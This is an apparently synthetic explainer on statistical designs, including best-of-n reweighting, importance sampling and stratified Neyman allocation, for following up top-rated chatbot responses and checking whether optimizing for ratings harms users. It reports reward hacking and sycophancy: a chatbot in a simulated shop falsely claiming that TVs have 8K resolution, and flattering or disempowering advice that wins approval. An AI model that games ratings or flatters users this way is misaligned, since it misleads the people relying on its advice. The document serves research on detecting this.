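# Sampling designs that oversample top-rated and optimized AI outputs for outcome follow-up

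## Ratings, outcomes and what optimization does to them

Once a language model can write fluent text, chatbot developers train it to give more of the responses people rate highly and fewer of the ones people rate poorly. This works well when people can judge a response as soon as they read it. Advice is harder to judge because its value depends on what happens after someone acts on it, which may take weeks to show.

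A person asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job for a start-up, gets an encouraging answer and clicks thumbs-up. That click is a *rating*, the immediate approval a response gets from a user or from a model that predicts user approval. Two months later, the person may be thriving in the new job or out of work. The *outcome* is the benefit or harm the response caused them. Learning it requires an *outcome follow-up*, which can mean recontacting the person, checking records or having an expert review the response. Ratings come in automatically, but follow-ups are slow and expensive, so a developer can afford only a few and has to choose which responses to follow up.

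In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Everyone rated the conversation right afterward and answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later. About 75% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, but the group's well-being by then was no better than the control group's. The control group matters because an outcome is a difference from what would have happened otherwise.

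Training usually uses ratings through a *reward model*, a second model that predicts them. In the standard method, described by Liu, Shi and Sun in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people prefer. It can then score as many new responses as training needs. Training sometimes uses raw clicks as well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal, which probably contributed to a marked rise in flattery and agreement. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started. In the arithmetic below, "rating" means whatever number the training would maximize.

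### Best-of-n

The simplest way to get higher ratings, *best-of-n*, does not change the model. It draws n responses to the same prompt from the *base model* (the model before any optimization against the rating), scores each one, and returns the one with the highest rating (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). A larger n means more *optimization pressure*.

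A response's *rating quantile*, u, is its position when all the base model's possible responses to a prompt are ranked by rating, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A response drawn at random from the base model is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The mean outcome of responses at quantile u is m(u). If ratings are a good guide to outcomes, m(u) rises with u. In *tail divergence*, m(u) rises over most of the range but drops near u = 1, so ratings and outcomes agree on average but disagree among the highest-rated responses.

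The winner of n draws sits below position u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's position, n·uⁿ⁻¹, and so

mean outcome under best-of-n = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹·m(u) du.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity, treats it as standard, and builds on it. The identity uses only the order of the ratings, so doubling every rating would not change the result. The curve m(u) is a property of the base model alone, so anyone who knew it could calculate the mean outcome for every n without running the selection.

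At n = 1 the weight is flat, so the top tenth of ratings gets 10% of it. For any n, the top tenth gets 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 81% at n = 16 and over 99% at n = 64. At n = 64, almost half the weight is on the top hundredth. A follow-up study that divided its effort evenly over the base model's responses would devote nine-tenths of it to responses that best-of-64 almost never returns.

We cannot tell from ratings whether optimizing AI outputs for them helps people. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the highest-rated of n responses from a base model has an n/(n+1) chance of being rated above a fresh response from the same model. This holds whatever the rating measures, so at n = 64 the win rate would be 98% even if the ratings were random numbers.

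### Training as reweighting

Training changes the model itself. Liu and colleagues give the usual objective as the mean rating minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a multiple of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the *optimized model*'s distribution of responses has moved from the base model's. It is the average, over the optimized model's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the optimized model than under the base model. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical. In a post explaining best-of-n, OpenAI gives a useful special case. If one keeps drawing from the base model until a response falls in a chosen subset, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. Answering only with responses from the top 1% of ratings therefore gives a KL divergence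 of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

This objective has an exact solution:

optimized probability ∝ base probability × e^(β·rating)

where β sets the optimization pressure, with a weaker penalty giving a larger β. Training, on this picture, is a reweighting of what the base model already does. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls it an idealized form of the real procedure, and approximates it without any training by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. The formula is easiest to read as odds, the way *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, puts it. Between any two responses, optimization multiplies the odds by e raised to β times the difference in their ratings. With β = 3, a response rated one point higher becomes about 20 times likelier relative to its rival. The outcome appears nowhere in the formula, so a worse response with a better rating gains at the better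 one's expense.

Because the weight is exponential, mistakes at the top of the rating scale matter most. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that when a reward model reverses the order of the best responses but gets all the others right, performance can look acceptable while the KL divergence is small, then collapses as the divergence grows. They also tested a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly, and its results soon approached the best achievable.

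Best-of-n and reweighting can produce similar distributions. Khalaf and colleagues show that a variant of best-of-n with a random n comes within 0.007 nats of the reweighted distribution if the ratings are spread evenly. However, best-of-n depends only on the order of the ratings, while reweighting depends on their size. If the top-rated response is only slightly ahead of the runner-up, best-of-n still selects it whenever it is among the n samples, but reweighting raises its probability only slightly more than the runner-up's.

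For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, or very slightly less, which is 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 3.2 at n = 64. It grows so slowly that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats. OpenAI says its reinforcement learning typically reached that divergence before true quality began to fall. However, KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required far more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and a model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the rating.

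### A running example

Suppose one response in a thousand is *overrated*, meaning its rating is much higher than its outcome justifies. These responses always receive the top rating, but their outcomes are on average one standard deviation worse than those of other responses. In the career case, they might be answers that invent salary figures and promise that the start-up cannot fail. For the other 99.9%, assume ratings are a decent but noisy guide to outcomes, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5.

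The overrated responses barely affect the usual checks. They lower the mean outcome by 0.001 standard deviations and reduce the correlation between rating quantile and outcome from 0.489 to 0.486.

Best-of-n selection returns an overrated response whenever at least one of the n draws is overrated, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Outcomes in this table are in standard deviations from the average ordinary response.

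| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that an overrated response wins | Mean outcome if there were no overrated responses | Mean outcome with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.2% | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 1.62 | −0.04 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 1.93 | −1.00 |

At n = 64, a developer would see a substantial improvement and have little reason to worry. At n = 1,000 the gain is gone, and at larger n people are worse off than with no selection at all. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of ratings has almost no effect until n reaches about 1/δ, which is 1,000 here.

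The same thing happens in training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model close to this example. The base model gives a bad output with small probability ε and a good one otherwise, and an AI judge rates the bad outputs higher than the good one by a margin γ. On samples from the base model, the judge's average error and mean squared error are both proportional to ε, so the judge looks well calibrated. Optimization then multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(βγ). With ε = 0.001, bad outputs rise from 0.1% of responses to 13% when βγ is 5, and to 96% when it is 10.

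This deliberately extreme example assumes that every prompt carries the same one-in-a-thousand risk, and the result depends on that assumption more than it may seem. If all the overrated responses instead came from one prompt in a hundred, where they made up a tenth of the answers, best-of-16 would already pick an overrated response on 81% of those prompts. No amount of selection could cause this on the other 99% of prompts. The average damage would be small, and it would fall on the same few users.

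Tail divergence is also not the norm, as far as anyone has measured. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of reward model and task on public data, with correctness as the outcome. In six combinations, all in code generation, the top-rated eighth of responses did worse than the average response. This gives some reassurance about common defects but much less about rare ones, because the data held 32 responses per prompt and a one-in-a-thousand defect would barely have shown up.

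### Noise and systematic overrating

Top-rated responses can disappoint for two quite different reasons, and only one of them makes optimization harmful in the ordinary case.

One is regression to the mean. Say that a rating is the outcome plus independent noise. The responses at the top got there partly by being good and partly by luck, and the luck does the user no good. For bell-curve noise, Gao and colleagues give the expected outcome of a response with a known rating:

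expected outcome = average outcome + (rating − average rating) × Var(outcome) / (Var(outcome) + Var(noise)).

A correlation of 0.5 means that the noise has three times the variance of the outcome, so the fraction is one quarter. In the running example without its overrated responses, the best-of-64 winner has a rating 4.7 outcome standard deviations above average and an expected outcome 1.17 above average. The rating exaggerates the gain fourfold, but the expected outcome still rises with more selection.

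*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, and considers it the easiest version of the problem to correct for, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount. The discount corrects only the forecast. It shrinks every rating towards the average without changing their order, so the same response still ranks first.

The effect of rating noise on outcomes depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. Gui and colleagues show that with bell-curve noise, the mean outcome keeps rising as n grows. With somewhat fatter tails (the Laplace distribution), it levels off above the base model's average. With very heavy tails, it eventually falls back to that average, because an extreme rating is then almost entirely noise. Selection no longer helps in that case, but it doesn't leave people worse off on average than the base model would.

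The other reason is systematic overrating, where whatever earns the high rating also tends to accompany a bad outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this happens. When people rate advice immediately, they are rating their prediction of how things will turn out, and the advice itself shapes that prediction. In the paper's simulated shop, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. None of the options has it, but the chatbot claims that two do, so the customer leaves satisfied with the wrong television. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while actual usefulness fell. Language models played the customers in that training, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs among real people.

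There is some evidence from real people too. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters, including career decisions, with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks or go without one. Those who got a chatbot that affirmed their views found the conversations more helpful than those who got a neutral one, but they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, but the study was randomized.

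In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave less favourable ratings to the assistant that held most firmly to correct answers under pressure. But the versions the researchers had made extra sycophantic scored no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable enough.

Selecting for high ratings can systematically favor bad advice even when ratings are not too high on average. Suppose that bad advice divides people, so that some love it and others see through it, while good advice gets steady, moderate approval. The rating errors could average zero for both kinds of advice, but the highest ratings would still go mostly to bad advice, because only bad advice gets errors that large. Gui and colleagues prove that in such a case best-of-n can do worse than picking at random, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

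*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the point where further optimization becomes useless *weak Goodhart* and the point where it does harm *strong Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ordinary noise flattens the slope of the curve m(u), which a modest number of follow-ups almost anywhere along the curve would reveal. The dangerous kind of systematic overrating bends the curve down at the far right, and follow-ups elsewhere provide almost no information about that bend.

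### Four views on where follow-ups should go

One view is that follow-ups should go to a representative sample of the responses people receive. This gives an unbiased estimate of the average outcome for current users and requires no assumptions about where the problems are. But the sample would include few overrated responses, with an average of only one per 1,000 follow-ups in the running example.

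A second approach still uses the base model's responses but divides them by rating quantile into *strata*, groups that each have their own sampling rate. The top strata get far more than their share of follow-ups, and weighting the results afterwards corrects the estimate of the overall average. The aim is to measure m(u) at the high quantiles that optimization favors.

In other designs, researchers would deliberately optimize responses against the rating, using best-of-n or a short training run. They would then randomly assign people the optimized or the ordinary response and compare the two groups' outcomes. In a cheaper variant, experts label responses that such training could plausibly make common, before any user sees them.

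The last view treats the problem as a search for responses that would win high approval but do little good. People or programs look for them anywhere in the space of possible responses, and the follow-ups go to whatever they find. This can uncover a failure that the base model produces once in a million answers, but the search alone doesn't show whether training would ever lead to the same failure.

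## The case for following up a representative sample

A developer could pick 1,000 of last month's conversations at random and find out how each one turned out for the user. The sample average would be an unbiased estimate of the average for the whole month, with a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, even if the developer is wrong about where the chatbot fails. The study also wouldn't expose anyone to new answers, because it only follows up on ones users have already received. The same 1,000 outcomes can also help with later questions, such as whether career advice turns out worse than health advice.

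Developers want to know about the responses that optimization will favor. Supporters of random sampling reasonably argue that developers can learn about these from a random sample, even though it consists mostly of other responses. The favored responses are in the sample too, only in the wrong proportions, which developers can correct by weighting the results.

### Reweighting the sample

Take N responses to one prompt, all with known outcomes, and sort them from the lowest rating to the highest. To predict what best-of-n would do, imagine every possible group of n responses from the N, pick the highest-rated member of each group, and average the winners' outcomes. Nobody has to list the groups. The response in position i wins a group if it belongs to the group and the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 responses below it. It therefore wins C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) groups, where C(a,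 b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives

predicted mean outcome = Σ [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × (outcome of response i),

where the sum runs from i = n to N. With five responses and n = 2, the weights from worst-rated to best-rated are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

OpenAI recommended this estimator in a 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law. The naive alternative is to run best-of-n many times and average the results, which uses up n responses for every winner. The estimator uses the same responses more efficiently, and one set of outcomes is enough for every n up to N. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about a model that answers questions by browsing the web, gives the derivation and reports that the method predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. That result supports the arithmetic, but it is little evidence about later outcomes, because the method averaged scores from a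 second reward model, and the people whose preferences it predicted were judging answers they had just read.

The method has also detected a real decline. Gui and colleagues used 256 answers to each of 500 math problems, where a computer can check every answer. When one reward model scored the answers without seeing the questions, the accuracy of the highest-scoring of n answers peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The researchers found this without giving anyone an optimized answer. However, they had 128,000 outcomes, which would be infeasible to collect for career advice.

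Tied ratings need a small adjustment. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-n with further training for image generators, gives every response in a tied group the group's average outcome. This is equivalent to breaking ties at random. Thumbs-up clicks alone therefore can't support much reweighting, because all the approved responses are tied for first place.

A more serious problem is that the formula needs many responses to the same prompt, while a sample of real use usually has only one response to each prompt. Ranking all the responses together would predict the effect of choosing among different people's conversations, which a chatbot cannot do. It would also favor prompts that get high ratings whatever the answer.

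A developer can use the sample to estimate the mean outcome under best-of-n fairly inexpensively. For each followed-up response, the developer draws several hundred more responses to the same prompt, scores them all with the reward model, and works out the original response's rating quantile u. Nobody sees the extra responses, and none of them needs a follow-up. The developer then multiplies each outcome by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the density of the best-of-n winner's quantile, and averages over the sample to get the estimate.

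### What reweighting costs

Reweighting gives most of the sample almost no say in the answer. The *effective sample size* measures the loss: it is the number of equally weighted observations that would be as precise as the weighted ones. If outcomes vary about equally at all ratings, a weighted average has variance

(outcome variance) × Σw² / (Σw)²,

while a plain average of k outcomes has variance (outcome variance)/k. Setting the two equal gives k = (Σw)²/Σw².

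For best-of-n the weights are n·uⁿ⁻¹, with u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average is 1, and the average of their squares is ∫₀¹ n²·u²ⁿ⁻² du = n²/(2n−1). The effective sample size is therefore a fraction

(2n−1)/n²

of the actual one, or roughly 2/n when n is large. For 1,000 follow-ups, this works out as follows.

| n | Effective sample size | Approximate standard error (standard deviations) | Weight on the top-rated response |
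|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 438 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 121 | 0.09 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 31 | 0.18 | 6.4% |

Thirty-one effective observations are still useful. In the running example, 1,000 random follow-ups would clearly show that best-of-64 improves the mean outcome by about one standard deviation. Overrated responses lower the mean outcome by 0.13 standard deviations, which is smaller than the standard error, so the sample would not show how much harm they do. The results also depend heavily on luck, since more than a third of such samples would contain no overrated responses.

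A developer would need about 32,000 follow-ups to get 1,000 effective observations at n = 64. With a pool of 1,000 responses to one prompt, the estimate at n = 1,000 is the outcome of the single top-rated response, and the estimator is undefined for any larger n. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve past the size of the pool, because a defect at still higher quantiles could make the curve fall.

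### Reweighting to a trained model

The same idea works for a model optimized through training. The weight on each response is its probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the base model. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The developer can calculate both probabilities by running the two models on the text, before any users interact with the optimized model.

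Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of samples needed is roughly e raised to the KL divergence (e^KL). The KL divergence is the log-likelihood ratio between the optimized and base models, averaged over the optimized model's responses, so a typical response from the optimized model is about e^KL times likelier there than under the base model. A base-model sample much smaller than e^KL will usually contain too few such responses.

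A sample of this size is feasible for modest amounts of training, since e³ is about 20 and e⁵ is about 148. But OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached 10 nats, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, nearly ten times the number of participants in the trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues.

Even 22,000 follow-ups are probably too few, because the theorem gives the required sample size only up to the typical fluctuation in the logarithm of the weights, which can be large. If ratings follow a bell curve and training follows the idealized exponential formula, then at 10 nats the logarithm of an optimized response's weight has a standard deviation of about 4.5. A response one standard deviation above the average therefore has a weight of nearly 2 million. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) sharpened the theorem in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, showing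 that the sample must be large compared with the weight of nearly every response drawn from the target distribution, not just a typical one. In this example, that means millions of follow-ups.

The effective sample size would suggest that even more follow-ups are needed. An inequality in *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) implies that the number of follow-ups per effective observation is at least e^KL, and there is no limit to how far it can exceed e^KL. For best-of-64, it is 32, while e^KL is 24. For the bell-curve example at 10 nats, it is e²⁰, or 485 million, while e^KL is 22,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis regard variance calculations as too pessimistic in cases like this, because a few enormous weights dominate them. But by either number, random follow-ups are an impractical way to study a heavily optimized model.

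Training often alters a response's length or style without much effect on its rating. A developer can keep those changes from inflating the weights by weighting on ratings alone. This assumes that a response with a given rating is as good for people when it comes from the optimized model as when it comes from the base model. That is a large assumption in a study of whether optimization breaks the link between ratings and outcomes, and making it gives up the main advantage of random sampling, that it requires no guesses.

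#### Knowing when the sample is too small

The standard error is often small even when the sample is inadequate. Chatterjee and Diaconis used sequences of 100 fair-coin tosses to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity's true value was known to be 1. The standard error calculated from the data stayed fairly small at sample sizes up to a million, but the actual error was often much larger. This happens because the responses with huge weights are missing from the sample. Until one of them is drawn, all the observed weights are small and the estimate looks precise.

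They suggest checking the heaviest observation's share of the total weight, and trusting the estimate only if this share is small on average, say below 1%. A developer can run this check using only ratings or model probabilities, before paying for any follow-ups. By that standard, 1,000 follow-ups are not quite enough even for best-of-16, where the top-rated response has 1.6% of the weight.

Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that a sample can pass the check when it should fail. Suppose the base distribution spreads its probability evenly over a large number of items, and the target distribution puts half of its probability on just one of them. A sample that misses this item will have perfectly even weights and pass the check. The running example is very similar, because optimization turns a one-in-a-thousand response into the usual answer.

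### A survey of 1.5 million conversations

If tens of thousands of follow-ups are too expensive, one option is to replace them with something cheap enough to apply to a million conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

The researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. A small model first removed conversations where this was hardly an issue, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest from "none" to "severe." Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, and the filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate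 or severe problem.

Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have contained, on average, less than one severe case of the most common kind. But at the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

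The survey also showed where the problems were concentrated, which a broad sample does well. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. In a later study of people seeking guidance, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic created training data from the situations where this happened most, and the rate in relationship guidance was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6.

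But none of this measures how people's lives went. The graders saw only the conversations, and the researchers say they mainly measured the potential for harm. They did look for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

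A response's potential for harm can also be a poor guide to whether it does harm. In one of the paper's test cases, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the chatbot to just decide what to do next. One response tells the user to stop working and eat something, and the grader counts it as supporting disempowerment. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. It is unclear which response would leave the user better off, and only a follow-up could show which one does.

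#### What the ratings showed

Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The rate was higher for conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential in all three categories.

Approval fell well below average where there were signs that someone had acted against their values or had adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so the consequences had begun to show by the time of the rating. People who had acted on distorted beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

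This evidence suggests that ratings and outcomes diverge, but it comes from people who chose to leave feedback. They may differ from other users, and they probably rate the conversations that went especially well or badly. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so it isn't clear how the same person would have rated a different answer.

A separate experiment tested whether optimization would make disempowering answers more common. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers, drew 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and applied best-of-n using a standard *preference model* (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. As n rose to 32, the share of disempowering responses did not change substantially. This is mildly reassuring about this preference model, though the grader was noisy and the prompts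 were not typical of real use. It also means that the preference model did little to discourage such answers.

#### Why thumbs-up is a weak filter

Since flagged conversations get more approval than average, it may seem sensible to follow up only conversations with a thumbs-up. Bayes' rule shows how much this would help:

share flagged among approved conversations / share flagged among all rated conversations = approval rate of flagged conversations / overall approval rate.

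The overall approval rate is 79.8%. The rate for flagged conversations is higher but can't exceed 100%, so flagged conversations are more common among approved conversations than among all rated ones, by a factor of at most 100/79.8, or about 1.25. If 5% of all rated conversations were flagged, at most 6.3% of the approved ones would be. A developer who followed up 1,000 approved conversations would find at most about as many flagged ones as in 1,250 rated conversations picked at random.

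This small gain would require leaving out every conversation that users disliked. The developer then could not tell whether approved conversations turn out better than the others. The sample would also contain fewer cases where people had acted against their values, because those cases got below-average approval.

Keeping only approved conversations is a weak filter. When four-fifths of conversations are approved, any given kind can be at most 25% more common among them than in the full set. This selection has a KL divergence of 0.23 nats, about the same as best-of-2. A reward model's scores allow a much stricter cutoff. Among the top 1% of responses, a defect could be up to 100 times as common as in a random sample.

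## The case for sampling by rating quantile

Supporters of sampling by rating quantile agree with supporters of random sampling that real responses should be selected for follow-up at random, with known probabilities, so that an unbiased estimate is possible. But they see no reason to make those probabilities equal when optimization will favor some responses far more than others.

### From ranking to estimate

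Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, describe the method for image classifiers, where the expensive step is having a person label a picture. For a developer with 100,000 recent chatbot responses and money for 1,000 follow-ups, it would work like this:

1. Rank. The developer finds each response's rating quantile u by scoring it against several hundred other responses to the same prompt.
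2. Cut. The developer divides the responses into strata, for example the bottom 90%, the next 9% and the top 1%. These hold 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 responses.
3. Allocate. Each stratum gets a quota of follow-ups, say 300, 300 and 400.
4. Follow up. The developer picks responses at random within each stratum and obtains their outcomes.
5. Estimate. The developer averages the outcomes within each stratum, then combines the three averages using the strata's true shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

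The last step is equivalent to giving every followed-up response an *inverse-probability weight*, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection. A response in the top stratum had a 400 in 1,000 chance, so it counts as 2.5 responses. One in the bottom stratum had a 300 in 90,000 chance, so it counts as 300. A response with selection probability p adds 1/p times its outcome to the total if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly its own outcome.

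That makes the estimate unbiased however the developer draws the strata. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any fixed quotas that give each stratum at least one follow-up. The ratings don't have to be accurate either, which matters in a study meant to find out whether they can be trusted. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) notes that a misleading score can still define strata, because the estimate relies on random sampling within them.

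### Quotas for the average and for best-of-n

The quotas affect only precision. If stratum h has weight W in the quantity the developer wants to estimate, its outcomes have standard deviation σ, and it gets k follow-ups, then the variance of the estimate is

Σ W²σ²/k,

summed over the strata and ignoring a small correction for strata that the sample nearly exhausts. One more follow-up in a stratum reduces the variance by about W²σ²/k². If that saving is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a follow-up across improves the estimate. The best quotas therefore make the saving equal everywhere, which happens when

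k ∝ W × σ.

This rule is called *Neyman allocation*. When the goal is the average over all current responses, W is the stratum's share of them, so the rule assigns more follow-ups to strata that are larger or have more variable outcomes. Fogliato and colleagues restate the classical result that, with correct standard deviations and large strata, Neyman allocation is at least as precise as allocation proportional to stratum size, which is at least as precise as simple random sampling.

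A developer who only wants to know how today's users are faring should not use a design that concentrates on the top 1%. Choi and colleagues simulated checking 200 of GPT-5.5's exam answers, stratified by the model's stated confidence. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal quotas for every stratum, 2.46 with proportional quotas, and 2.41 with Neyman quotas based on the true standard deviations. Equal quotas put too many checks in small strata that hardly affected the average.

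Best-of-n changes the weights. The winner of n draws falls below quantile u with probability uⁿ, so it falls in a stratum running from quantile a to quantile b with probability

W = bⁿ − aⁿ.

Under Neyman allocation, each stratum's quota is then proportional to (bⁿ − aⁿ) × σ. The table below applies this to 1,000 follow-ups in the running example, where one response in a thousand is overrated. The outcome standard deviation, σ, is between 0.85 and 1 in the two lower strata and between 1.1 and 1.2 in the top stratum, which mixes some of the best responses with all the overrated ones.

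| Stratum | Weight at n = 1 | Quota at n = 1 | Weight at n = 64 | Quota at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 90% | 906 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Next 9% | 9% | 82 | 52.4% | 445 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 12 | 47.4% | 554 |

With the n = 64 quotas, the standard error for the best-of-64 mean is about 0.03 standard deviations, compared with nearly 0.2 from reweighting 1,000 random follow-ups.

An even draw from the middle stratum would not resemble the best-of-64 winners in it, because a response at the stratum's upper edge is about 400 times as likely to be the winner as one at its lower edge. To correct for this, the developer can sample responses within the stratum at rates proportional to n·uⁿ⁻¹, divide the stratum into narrower ones, or draw evenly and weight the responses by n·uⁿ⁻¹ afterwards. Drawing evenly is the least efficient option, but it keeps the data useful for other values of n.

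That flexibility is useful because the n = 64 quotas leave only one follow-up for the bottom 90% of responses, which would make the estimate for current users useless. The 300/300/400 split from the earlier list is a sensible compromise, since it gives up a little precision about current users for much more precision about an optimized model. With even draws and weighting, its standard error is about 0.05 for both the current average and best-of-64.

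The 400 follow-ups in the top stratum would include about 40 overrated responses, whereas 1,000 random follow-ups would include about one. Even so, the developer would not see the problem from the stratum averages alone. Outcomes in the top 1% average 1.12, well above the 0.83 in the next 9%, because the good responses outnumber the overrated ones nine to one. The curve m(u) turns down only within the top 0.1%, so the developer has to split the top stratum at quantile 0.999. The mean outcome would then be −1 above the cut and 1.35 in the rest of the stratum. In a pool of 100,000, only 100 responses are above the cut, so the developer could follow up all of them.

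Finding those 100 responses takes a lot of computing. Several hundred redraws per prompt are too few to separate the top 0.1% from the rest of the top 1%, and even 300 redraws for every response in the pool would require generating 30 million answers. But the developer can rule out most responses early, because a response rated below 5 of its first 50 redraws is almost certainly not in the top 1%. The developer can then run thousands of redraws for the few that remain.

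### What rating errors cost at the top and at the bottom

The quotas above come from best-of-n, but the argument for concentrating on the top also applies to training. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about how the harm from a rating error depends on where in the range it occurs. They assume that, for each prompt, the true quality of the base model's responses and the ratings of those responses are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. They also assume that the rating is a fixed function of true quality, so equally good responses get equal ratings. Errors can then only change which responses get which ratings.

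Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on the optimization pressure β and not on the errors, so it is fair to compare different errors at the same β. The mean quality after training is

∫₀¹ m(u) · β·e^(βu)/(e^β − 1) du,

where m(u) is the true quality of the response with rating u. This is the best-of-n identity with an exponential weight in place of n·uⁿ⁻¹.

Zhang and colleagues use it to compare two kinds of faulty rating. "Top c% wrong" reverses the order of the best c% of responses, "worst c% wrong" reverses the order of the worst c%, and both rate the remaining responses correctly. With c = 10% and β = 10 (a KL divergence of 1.3 nats), perfect ratings would give a mean quality of 0.900. Reversing the top tenth lowers this by 0.010, while reversing the bottom tenth lowers it by about 0.000001. According to the formula, with c written as a fraction, the loss in mean quality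 from reversing the top is e^(β(1−c)) times the loss from reversing the bottom, or about 8,100 times here.

The comparison is a strong reason to care more about the top than the bottom, but 0.010 is still a small loss. Misordering the true top tenth does little damage because every response in it is good. Even with unlimited optimization pressure, the model would settle on responses of quality 0.9. Overrated responses from further down are more dangerous. If the rating moved the worst 1% of responses to the top, the formula gives a loss of 0.085 at the same β, eight times the loss from scrambling the top tenth. A developer therefore needs to know both how much weight the top stratum carries and what is in it, which only follow-ups can show.

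The assumption that ratings contain no random noise matters little. If equally good responses get different ratings, the formula still holds with m(u) as the average quality at rating u. The assumption that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 is more restrictive, because it turns quality into a ranking. An answer that costs someone their savings then counts as only slightly worse than one that wastes an afternoon, if the two are neighbors in the ranking. When a few outcomes are disastrous, errors among top-rated responses could do much more harm than the theorem suggests.

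Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ratings are less reliable among good responses. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, for each prompt, and a smaller model checked the responses against it. On 1,000 prompts, the rubric ratings matched GPT-4.1's own choice between two responses 66.2% of the time when the responses came from a weak model, but only 40.3% when they came from a stronger one. The rubrics often gave two good answers the same rating, and these ties counted as errors, so 40.3% does not mean the rubrics did worse than guessing.

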